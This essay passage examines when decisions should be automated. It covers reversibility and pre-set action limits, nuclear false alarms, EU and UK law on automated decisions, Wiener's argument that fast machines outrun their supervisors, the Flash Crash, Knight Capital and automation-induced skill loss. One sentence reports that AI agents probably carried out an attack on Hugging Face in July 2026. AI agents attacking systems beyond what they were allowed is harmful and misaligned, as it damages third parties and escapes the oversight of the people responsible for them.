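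His example of side effects was automatic speech recognition. According to a University of St Andrews lecture, he objected that it might cost too much even for a large hospital, that the Navy might use it to control ships, and that governments might use it to monitor telephone calls. He was wrong about the cost, since telephones now transcribe speech for almost nothing, and deaf people follow conversations through live captions. He was closer to the truth about surveillance. In 2015 The Intercept reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the American National Security Agency had for years been turning calls into searchable text. Nobody could withdraw speech recognition now, though few people would want to.

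Weizenbaum's ban on some kinds of work is therefore hard to apply without first settling a moral disagreement. His warning about irreversible effects is easier to apply, because people who disagree about what a therapist is for can still agree that an action can't be undone.

### Setting limits for a fast machine

A recent proposal for computer security, where attacks often move faster than people can, centres on reversibility. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, suggests that an accountable person should set limits in advance, called an "action envelope". The machine acts at once within these limits, and people audit a sample of its actions afterwards. It has no power to take any other action without approval, even when the action can't wait.

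Suppose someone is trying thousands of stolen passwords a minute on a shop's website. The owner might let software block any internet address for half an hour, but no more than a hundred addresses at a time. If it blocks a customer by mistake, they can log in again when the half hour is up. Deleting the accounts under attack would also stop the thief, but the owner doesn't let the software do this because it might permanently erase customers' records.

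Ghanem calls reversibility the most important of his criteria because it "converts an error into a cost". The other criteria are how severe the harm would be, how the available time compares with the time a competent reviewer needs, whether an independent check exists, and whether an enemy can tamper with the inputs. He always leaves changes to the envelope to people, but does not assume that a person must approve everything else. In a 2025 American competition that allowed no human help, programs found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in software. Ghanem is content to let such programs run freely in isolated test systems.

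His measure for an independent check is useful well beyond security. Let a program that writes software produce a flawed piece of code 10 per cent of the time, and let a checking program miss 20 per cent of flaws that somebody else has planted. If the two fail independently, 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 per cent of the code will be flawed and still pass. Ghanem divides the share that really does get through by this figure and calls the result ρ:

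ρ = observed escape rate / (flaw rate × miss rate)

If 6 per cent gets through, ρ is 3, and the checker is missing 60 per cent of the writer's flaws. That may happen when both programs learned from the same material and do badly on the same things. He hypothesises that writing, defending and testing programs built on one model will fail together in this way, and says that nobody has yet measured it across all three.

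The framework is an untested proposal. The word "reversible" also needs care, because undoing an action does not always undo its consequences. If a bank freezes an account on Friday and the customer loses a flat because his deposit did not arrive, unfreezing the account on Monday won't get the flat back. Actions that are harmless one at a time may also do serious damage together, which is why the shop's envelope limits the number of blocks. An owner has to ask whether people can undo the consequences at the volume the machine will actually reach.

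### Questions to ask before automating a decision

Combining these conditions gives a short list that a bank, a court or an army could work through:

1. **Time.** Is the time budget shorter than a person needs, and is the deadline real?
2. **Criterion.** Do people agree on what a good result is, and does the machine measure that result or something merely close to it?
3. **Reversibility.** Can people undo a mistake, including its consequences, before it does serious harm?
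4. **Experience.** Have there been enough similar cases, with known results, to test the machine?
5. **Appeal.** Can somebody whom the machine has wronged get a fresh decision from a person or procedure unlikely to repeat the error?

| Case | Too little time for a person? | Agreed criterion? | Reversible? | Tested on similar cases? | Appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns against flying bombs, 1944 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, within weeks | No |
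| Retinal screening | No | Yes | Usually, at the next test | Yes | To a specialist |
| Bail score | No | In dispute | Not the days spent in jail | Yes, on past records | To a judge, if the law allows |
| Robodebt | No | Yes, but the program measured something else | Only years later | Only in limited circumstances | One case at a time |

Lack of time and better accuracy are each a reason to automate, and the other answers help show whether that reason is strong enough, so simply adding up the good answers would be a mistake. Retinal screening has no urgent deadline, but its tests are cheap and fairly accurate, and the remaining answers are good. The guns had two bad answers, but Hill gave them a separate zone, which left the gunners very few chances to make the irreversible mistake.

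Robodebt would have failed at the second question if anyone had put it seriously, and its appeals left the faulty procedure alone.

### Nuclear launch

In 1964 Wiener knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States and Russia were toying with the idea of using learning machines to decide when to push the nuclear button. Speed looks like a strong argument for automating this decision. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries, and one from a submarine near the coast may take less than fifteen minutes. Some of that time goes to detecting the attack, assessing it and reaching the president, who might then have less than ten minutes to decide.

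But a president has to decide within minutes only if his policy is to fire land-based missiles before they can be hit. Submarines at sea would survive an attack and could retaliate hours or days later, so a country that has them can choose to allow much more time for the decision. Waiting would mean losing some missiles in an attack, and perhaps some control over the rest.

The case for automating a nuclear launch is weaker still on other grounds. People do not agree on what a good result would be once an attack has begun, or on whether retaliation would serve any purpose. Nobody can recall a missile in flight or appeal the decision to launch it. As Wiener wrote, "in the game of atomic warfare, there are no experts", so designers cannot train or test a launching machine on real attacks, and the warning systems have a record of false alarms.

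On 9 November 1979, screens at American command centres showed a massive Soviet attack because data from an exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though he was not on board. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and declared a false alarm within minutes.

On 3 June 1980, displays at command posts showed incoming missiles, but the numbers kept changing and differed from one post to another. Bomber crews started their engines. A 46-cent computer chip had failed and was putting 2s where there should have been zeros, and the false alarm happened again three days later.

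On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not much trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Even so, he later put the odds that the attack was real at about even. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm. Petrov did not control any missiles, and some historians doubt that Soviet leaders would have launched on such a warning, so the claim that he single-handedly prevented a war is probably too strong.

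False alarms should outnumber real ones because attacks are so rare. If a warning system never misses an attack, gives one false alarm every two years, and has a one in a thousand chance of facing a real attack each year, then over a thousand years it will give about 500 false alarms and one true one. Any particular alarm therefore has roughly a 0.2 per cent chance of being real.

Requiring satellites and radar to agree before a program acts is a good rule, and officers followed something like it. A defender of automation could fairly argue that a program with this rule would have rejected all three alarms. But the rule is a fail-safe device in Wiener's sense, which protects only against failures that somebody has already imagined. The officers of 1979 did not need to have imagined an exercise running in the live system to see that something was wrong.

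The best argument for some automation is that it could give leaders more time. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership. A leader who trusts such a system does not have to fire on a doubtful warning. By most accounts, though, the designers left the final step to a few officers in a bunker, and submarines provide much of the same reassurance without such a system.

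Governments have so far promised to keep people in control. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made a similar commitment. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of that decision. Russia has not joined either statement. None of these commitments is a binding treaty, and no state can inspect another's command software to check that it has kept its word. The word "informing" in the American promise matters because a president who approves a launch based on a machine's analysis is in much the same position as the Patriot crew.

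### What the law requires

Laws on automated decisions about individuals deal mainly with the effect on the person and the route of appeal. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) breaks it into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An online refusal of credit is a standard example. A French law of 1978 had already barred courts from basing decisions that assess human behaviour on automated processing alone.

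An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The rule still applies if a clerk simply approves every score, because European regulators read it as covering decisions that get only "a token review" from a person.

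In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union extended the rule's reach by holding that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Rijo also describes the court's February 2025 ruling that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that claims a trade secret must submit that claim to a regulator or court rather than simply refuse to answer.

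In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decision-making and for telling drivers too little about profiling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Biçer's *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* (2026) reports that Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare. The company had also removed drivers over their ratings. Uber can restore an account quickly, but a driver who can't work for two weeks still has to pay rent. Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. It told Nairametrics that it had ended the fraud suspensions in 2021 and the ratings-based removals in 2022, and that its policies now include human review (*Uber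 hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions*, 2026).

The European Commission wants to amend Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 package that Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, describes as an attempt to cut the cost of complying with digital rules. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026), Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights objects to the new test of when automation is necessary for a contract, fearing that a company could justify automation simply because it had built its business around it. Supporters could answer that some customers want an instant loan. Member state governments agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has settled its own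 position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 remains in force until the Council and Parliament agree.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, including many used in lending, hiring and policing, to design them so that a person can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These requirements are close to what Parasuraman and colleagues recommended, but being able to stop a system does not guarantee that a person will know when to do so.

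These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. It adopted the AI part of the package on 29 June 2026 (Society for Computers and Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*). The National Law Review reported in July that the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules.

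Britain has loosened its law further. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Rijo explains that organisations may now automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, except when they use especially sensitive data such as health records. A British lender no longer has to show that a fully automated refusal fits one of three exceptions. It must tell applicants about the decision and let them make their case, ask for a person to intervene and contest the result. These safeguards protect people who object but do little for those who never make contact, like most recipients in the Robodebt trials.

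## Wiener's argument that a fast machine escapes its supervisor

The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to give someone the means to stop those systems. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that this power may be of little use if the machine is much faster than the person supervising it. He was answering people who saw no danger because they believed that nothing can come out of a machine that hasn't been put into it, and concluded that its owner can change its course at any time. Wiener rejected both the premise and the conclusion. His argument against the conclusion doesn't depend on his argument against the premise, and it has held up better.

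### The steps of the argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Over a limited range of tasks, machines act much faster and more precisely than people, so they can outperform people without being more intelligent.
2. People may be able to understand anything a machine does sooner or later, but perhaps only long after it has finished.
3. Criticism that depends on this understanding may therefore come too late to matter.
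4. The power to stop a machine is no use to somebody who lacks the information that it is time to stop it.

If all four hold, people can control a machine in theory but fail to control it in practice. Wiener therefore wanted people's understanding of their machines to keep pace with the machines' performance.

Wiener's claim about performance is modest, and hardly anyone disputes it. He thought the brain was superior at the higher levels of reasoning. A chess player picks a move, but he may also revise his strategy after studying old games, or decide that old games are no longer a useful guide because styles of play have changed. Machines in 1960 could pick moves and were beginning to revise their strategies. Wiener expected people to stay ahead at some level for a long time, though that level would keep rising.

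People understand a fast machine's decisions late partly because there are so many of them. Suppose a machine makes a thousand decisions a second and an auditor needs a minute to understand each one. She would need nearly 17 hours to understand one second's output. She can check a sample, which finds common faults quickly. But if one decision in 10,000 is faulty, she has to check about 7,000 to have an even chance of finding one. That takes more than a hundred hours, during which the machine makes about 40,000 more faulty decisions.

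Learning also makes a machine harder to supervise. IBM's draughts program reviewed the records of past games and changed the weights it gave to pieces, mobility and other features. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the man who had programmed it. He knew how the program adjusted its weights, but he couldn't predict from this what it would do next. Wiener concluded that such methods leave designers and operators without an effective understanding of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions.

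To explain why a stop control isn't enough, he turned to medicine. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have perfectly good muscles and motor nerves. But his muscles, tendons and joints no longer tell him where his legs are or whether he is about to fall, so he can't stand up. Wiener thought this could be as great a deprivation as paralysis. A supervisor with no stop button resembles the paralysed patient, and one who has a button but can't tell what the machine is doing resembles the ataxic one. (Some ataxic patients manage to walk by watching their feet, so a second source of information can help if it is quick enough.)

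His other example is a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt with an enormous stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. Suppose the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day and customers buy 60,000. After six months he would have about 7 million left over. A factory twice as fast would leave him with about 25 million, roughly three and a half times as many.

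Six months is plenty of time to press a switch. The owner fails because he learns of the unsold bottles too late, and a weekly stock count would probably save him. Wiener's remark about the switch therefore also applies to slow machines. Speed makes the problem more serious because a fast machine does more harm during the same delay. Wiener wrote that when a machine's action is too fast and irrevocable for anyone to step in, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

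### Two controllers on different time scales

Wiener generalised this into a claim that two controllers on very different time scales work badly together, whichever is faster. In his example of the reverse case, the faster one is an individual scientist taking part in the development of science, for which fifty years are like a day in a person's life. The scientist sees only a small part of that development and can only partly judge whether his work will serve the ends he cares about.

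A shower is a more familiar case. Suppose the water is at 30 degrees, the bather wants 38, and each nudge of the tap adds four degrees but takes 20 seconds to reach him. Two nudges would be right. If he nudges the tap every five seconds until he feels a change, he will have nudged it four times before any warmer water arrives. The water will then heat up to 46 degrees and scald him, because he adjusted the tap faster than the plumbing could respond.

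The claim is too strong as a general rule, though. A thermostat may switch a boiler on and off many times a day while its owner touches the setting twice a year, and the house stays warm. Engineers often put one controller inside another and make the inner one several times faster, so that it settles before the outer one makes its next correction. This works when the slower party sets only the target and can tolerate whatever goes wrong before it next checks, which the bottle factory's owner could not.

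### Samuel's replies

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the draughts program that Wiener used as evidence, replied in *Science* in September 1960, adding "A Refutation" to Wiener's title. He wrote that a machine has no will and that, "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in", as Pessimists Archive quotes him. He allowed an exception for occasional malfunctions. In a longer extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he explains that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified.

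This contradicts Wiener's thesis that machines can be original and go beyond the limitations of their designers. It also counts against his comparison of intelligent machines to a clever Greek slave who ends up governing his Roman master. But it does not challenge the four premises. The bottle factory ruins its owner by carrying out only his intention. To refute the argument about speed, Samuel would have had to show that whoever puts something into a machine knows in time what will come out. His own program beat him using only what he had put into it, and people have spent centuries finding out what follows from the rules of chess, which fit on a page.

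His point does have a practical use. If a failure began with something people wrote, they can look for the problem there before they start the machine.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field neither a myth nor a threat to man. He returned to Wiener almost twenty years later, when he sent comments on an earlier Wiener paper to Pesi Masani, the editor of Wiener's collected works. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) complained of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He wrote that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that the computer would contribute a great deal to human progress.

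That objection to Wiener's conclusion rests on how things had turned out, and in 1981 it was fair, because computers had done far more good than harm. But it doesn't show which premise was false. A technology can be very beneficial overall and still occasionally cause a disaster that nobody can stop in time, and in many uses of computers in 1981, a person still stood between the output and the action. In the same file of drafts, Samuel conceded that recent advances in chips would have greatly increased Wiener's worry. He also accused Wiener's followers of blaming the computer for human failings. Wiener could have agreed that the failings were human, since he wrote in 1952 that the dangers of machines were those of our own stupidities in material form. In 1960 he was asking what happens when machines carry out such stupidities faster than anyone can notice them.

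### The Flash Crash

Share trading is a good test of Wiener's argument because machines do most of it, at great speed, and regulators can reconstruct events from the exchanges' records. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour. The main account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate American futures and share markets.

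Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm, soon identified in the press as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion to insure its shares against a fall. The E-Mini is a future whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The firm could have sold by hand or through a broker, but it chose a program that sold 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that the sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier one of similar size had taken more than five hours.

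A rule tied to volume can feed on itself. Let B be the number of contracts that others trade each minute for reasons of their own, and S the number that the program sells. If fast traders pass each of the program's contracts on, so that it changes hands m times in all, the total volume is B + mS. The program then sells 0.09(B + mS) in the next minute. If its sales settle at a steady level, that level is

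S = 0.09B / (1 − 0.09m)

With an invented B of 10,000, the program's sales settle at about 990 contracts a minute if nobody passes the contracts on (m = 1), about 1,640 if m is 5, and 9,000 if m is 10. If m is above about 11, sales keep growing.

Something like this happened, though the real market was much messier. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, first bought many of the contracts and then tried to sell them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. By 2:45 investors who meant to reduce their holdings had sold about 80,000 contracts net, while those who meant to increase them had bought only about 50,000, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The E-Mini fell 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

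The last part of the fall was too quick for anyone to follow. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for the CME, the Chicago exchange that runs the E-Mini market, described a drop of 12.75 points, more than 1 per cent, in about half a second. At 2:45:28 the drop triggered Stop Logic, an automatic control that paused trading for five seconds. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none of them (IFM, 2011). When trading resumed, the price climbed more than 40 points, according to CME Group.

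Share prices kept falling for another minute or two. The Dow Jones index of thirty large companies reached its low at 2:47, 9.16 per cent below the previous day's close, according to SEC testimony. Many trading firms had set their programs to stop when prices moved sharply, so that staff could check what was happening. With those programs idle, some shares sold for as little as a cent, because the only bids left were placeholders that nobody had meant to honour. A few others sold for $100,000 a share. That evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier.

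The Dow recovered most of its losses and closed 348 points down. But Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, later estimated that the fall had triggered over $2 billion of individual investors' stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell once a price drops to a certain level. If those orders went through at 10 per cent below the closing price, which she considered a conservative assumption, the investors lost more than $200 million.

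Not everyone accepts this account of the cause. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that Waddell & Reed denied its trades were disruptive. In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to manipulating the E-Mini market with large sell orders that he intended to cancel. Prosecutors maintained that such orders had contributed to the crash, though how much they contributed is still disputed.

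People had no time to act in that last half-second, so only an automatic control could have helped. The preceding 13 minutes are harder to excuse, because Waddell & Reed's staff could presumably have halted the program and the falling price was on every screen. But they and many others did not realize how few real buyers remained, because heavy trading normally suggests that there are plenty. One lesson of the staffs' report, reprinted in Misunderstood Finance (2010), is that high volume is not a reliable sign of many buyers in a volatile market. The program kept selling until about 2:51, well after prices had begun to recover.

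When cautious firms in the share market halted their programs all at once, prices fell further, because other people were relying on those programs to keep buying. Wiener doesn't discuss this difficulty. His examples assume that switching the machine off is safe once somebody knows enough to do it.

The episode strongly supports Wiener's premise that understanding comes late. The crash took minutes, and the regulators' final report came out nearly five months later, on 30 September. The lag was shorter after an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack.

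### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. On 1 August 2012 a software fault cost it more than $460 million, and the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. The firm used a program called a router to break up customers' orders and send the pieces to exchanges. The router still contained a function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and nobody tested whether the function still worked.

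In July 2012 Knight was supposed to install new code on all eight of the router's servers, but a technician missed one. Knight had no rule requiring a colleague to check his work. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg, so when the market opened on 1 August, the signal started Power Peg on the missed server. Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept sending orders long after it had bought or sold everything the customers wanted.

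The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back.

At first, Knight had time to act. Its systems sent staff 97 e-mails with the words "Power Peg disabled" before trading began at 9:30. The first went out at about 8:01, which left almost an hour and a half to find the fault. But Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

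Once trading had started, senior staff could see a huge position building up in an account that held trades the system couldn't match to orders, but they couldn't quickly tell where it was coming from. The monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy and didn't show the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technicians tried to repair the router while it was running, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. That started Power Peg on those servers too.

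This is very close to ataxia in Wiener's sense. The technicians could act, and did so promptly, but they made things worse because they did not know the state of the machine.

Samuel's maxim also holds. People had put in everything that came out of the router, some of it nine years earlier, and the people at Knight had forgotten about it. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode. A limit that worked at the machine's speed could have prevented it too. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. At the morning's average rate, the position would have passed that limit in under a second. A pre-authorised limit has to act on the machine directly, because a limit that only a person enforces works only if that person notices the breach.

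Knight needed a $400 million rescue within days and merged with another firm the following year. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying the findings. According to SEC (2013), this was the agency's first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

### The race for speed

Trading firms act within a thousandth of a second mainly because their competitors do; none of Knight's customers needed shares that quickly. Economists have measured how this competition between firms works.

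Suppose a dealer in New York offers to sell a share at $100.01. The S&P 500 future jumps in Chicago, and the share is now worth $100.05. The dealer's computer tries to withdraw the offer while nine other firms' computers try to accept it. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so any firm that pauses to deliberate will arrive last. If all ten are equally fast, the dealer loses nine times out of ten, and each loss costs him four cents a share. To cover these losses, he has to quote worse prices to everyone, including investors who have no interest in speed.

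Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, examined gaps of this kind between the E-Mini in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. The typical gap lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and seven thousandths in 2011. The firms' spending on faster equipment changed who won and how quickly, but the profit from each gap hardly changed. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between the two cities, which cut the round trip from 16 thousandths of a second to 13.

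Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, studied trading races using the London Stock Exchange's record of every message. This record includes failed attempts to trade or cancel, so it shows who lost each race, which records of completed trades don't. For each of the hundred largest British companies, they found about one race a minute. Races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person needs a tenth of a second to begin moving a hand, which is at least ten thousand times as long. Races made up about a fifth of all trading, and six firms accounted for over 80 per cent of the wins and losses.

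For an individual investor the cost is small, roughly half a cent on every $100 traded, but the paper estimated that about $5 billion a year was at stake in the world's share markets. Investors gained a lot when computers replaced human dealers, because the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. Defenders of fast trading cite this gain, but it supports automated trading in general and gives little support for making trades a few millionths of a second faster.

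The time-budget inequality rules out anyone taking part in these races in person. Unlike the deadline an anti-aircraft gunner faced, this one exists because the exchange serves whoever comes first, and the exchange could choose another rule.

### Batch auctions and circuit breakers

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges should collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at a single price. In the dealer's case, the nine other firms would have to outbid one another for his shares, and he would usually have time to withdraw the offer. A firm 10 millionths of a second faster than its rivals would gain an advantage only if the news broke in the last 10 millionths of a second, which is one ten-thousandth of the interval, so there would be almost no reward for extra speed.

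Few exchanges trade mainly in batches. Taiwan's stock exchange had long traded in batches every few seconds, but switched to continuous trading in 2020. Exchanges also earn money by selling fast connections and data, so they have little reason to make speed worthless.

A tenth of a second is still far too short for a person to judge anything. Batch auctions would end a wasteful race, but Knight's router could have flooded them with orders just as it flooded the ordinary market. A program instructed to trade regardless of price would also have continued to do so.

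Circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large price move, can give people time to think. The five-second pause in Chicago probably helped to end the E-Mini's fall, since the price turned at exactly that moment, though one case can't prove it. The United States already had a circuit breaker for the whole share market in 2010, but the fall was too small to trigger it. Within weeks, exchanges proposed five-minute pauses for individual shares, as the SEC told Congress. Since 2013 they have also refused trades outside a moving band around the recent price, and a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 stops the whole market for 15 minutes.

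These rules have a mixed record. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the market-wide halt took effect on four days, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time. On 24 August 2015, by contrast, nearly 1,300 halts in individual shares and funds made the confusion worse, because traders couldn't work out what a fund was worth while some of the shares in it were not trading.

A trading halt can also speed up the fall it is meant to interrupt, if people sell early because they fear being unable to sell later. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. On 7 January prices fell 5 per cent within a quarter of an hour of the opening. After the 15-minute pause, traders sold so fast that the market closed for the day almost at once. The regulator suspended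 the rule that evening.

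## How supervising a machine weakens attention and skill

Wiener's supervisor fails because she learns too late what a fast machine has done. She may also fail when the machine is slow and its display is clear, because months of watching a machine that works may weaken her ability to notice faults and to correct them. *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of this process. Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote it, was a psychologist at University College London and wrote mainly about the operators of industrial plants.

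### Bainbridge's ironies

Her argument begins with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to remove him. But the designer's own mistakes can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. The designer also can't work out how to automate everything, so the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks. The operator usually has to check that the machine is working and take over when it isn't.

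Taking over from a machine requires manual skill. When an experienced operator moves a process to a new level, he makes few adjustments and the output changes smoothly, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. This skill decays without practice, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when. An expert who has spent a year only watching may therefore handle the controls like a beginner, and when the output starts to swing, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or his own correction was clumsy. Because he takes over only when something has already gone wrong, he needs more skill than an ordinary operator, but he has probably lost some of his through lack of practice.

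A supervisor needs to know how the plant behaves. People remember what they use, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would lack this experience. If so, automation will look safer under the first generation of supervisors than under later ones.

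Even a knowledgeable operator needs time to work out the plant's current state. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A supervisor who has to respond suddenly to an alarm has had no such preparation.

Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's experiments that nobody can watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour, so an alarm has to do the watching, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Managers can make the operator write down readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. A good automatic controller may also hide a fault. If a pipe is slowly clogging, the controller opens a valve a little further each hour, and the operator sees a steady flow until the valve is fully open. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

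If a company installs a computer because the computer makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks him to check those decisions, it gives him what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". He can't follow the calculations as fast as the computer makes them, so he can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

The more reliable a machine is, the less practice its operators get at taking over from it. If a plant needs someone to take over ten times a year and five crews share the shifts, each crew takes over twice a year on average. If engineers make the machine a hundred times more reliable, each crew takes over once in fifty years. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training.

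The more reliable plant can still be safer, even with less practised crews. If practised crews fail in one takeover in a hundred, the original plant has an accident every ten years. If unpractised crews fail in half of theirs, the more reliable plant has one every twenty years. The ironies are a good reason for a company to expect less from its human backup, but not by themselves a reason to go back to manual control.

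### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the flight from its recorders.

The captain was resting, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the computers turned off the protections that normally prevent a stall. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The speed displays were wrong for about a minute at most, and the engines worked normally throughout. Pilots had a procedure for flying without airspeed readings by setting the nose angle and engine power.

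Neither copilot called for it. The one at the controls pulled the nose up, and in less than a minute the aircraft was outside the conditions in which it could fly safely. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither of them mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, but nobody in the cockpit recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea three minutes later.

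Much of this fits Bainbridge's account. The autopilot disconnected without advance warning when the instruments were least reliable, and the two pilots who had to take over had never trained in flying by hand at high altitude. No message identified the airspeed measurements as the problem. Crews in earlier incidents had also tended to dismiss the stall warning as false, so BEA thought other pilots might well fail to react to it too.

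The stall warning made things worse. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings that triggered the warning, so the warning stopped. Lowering the nose, the correct response, made the readings valid again and set the warning off. At least twice, the pilot seems to have responded by pulling up, which silenced it.

The crash is strong evidence that people may fail at a rare task they have hardly practised, but weaker evidence that the autopilot had weakened a skill, because the copilots had never been taught the relevant one. A warning that kept sounding might have helped as much as better training.

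The US accident investigator, the NTSB, came closer to describing a lost skill after an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a sea wall while landing at San Francisco in July 2013, killing three passengers. The airline's policy was to use automation as much as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on until they had descended to 1,000 feet. The pilot flying was experienced, but the NTSB said he "lacked critical flying skills". It found that he had unintentionally switched off the automatic airspeed control and that the crew did not watch the airspeed closely enough to notice.

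Accidents are a poor guide to how common such weakness is. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand-flying was mostly intact, even if they seldom practised. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires, such as keeping track of their position without the map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The result is tentative because the sample was small, but it suggests that the knowledge Bainbridge described may fade sooner than manual skill.

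### An assistant that is usually right

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) ran an experiment to test whether people miss things because the job is dull or because a machine is helping them. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment more fully.

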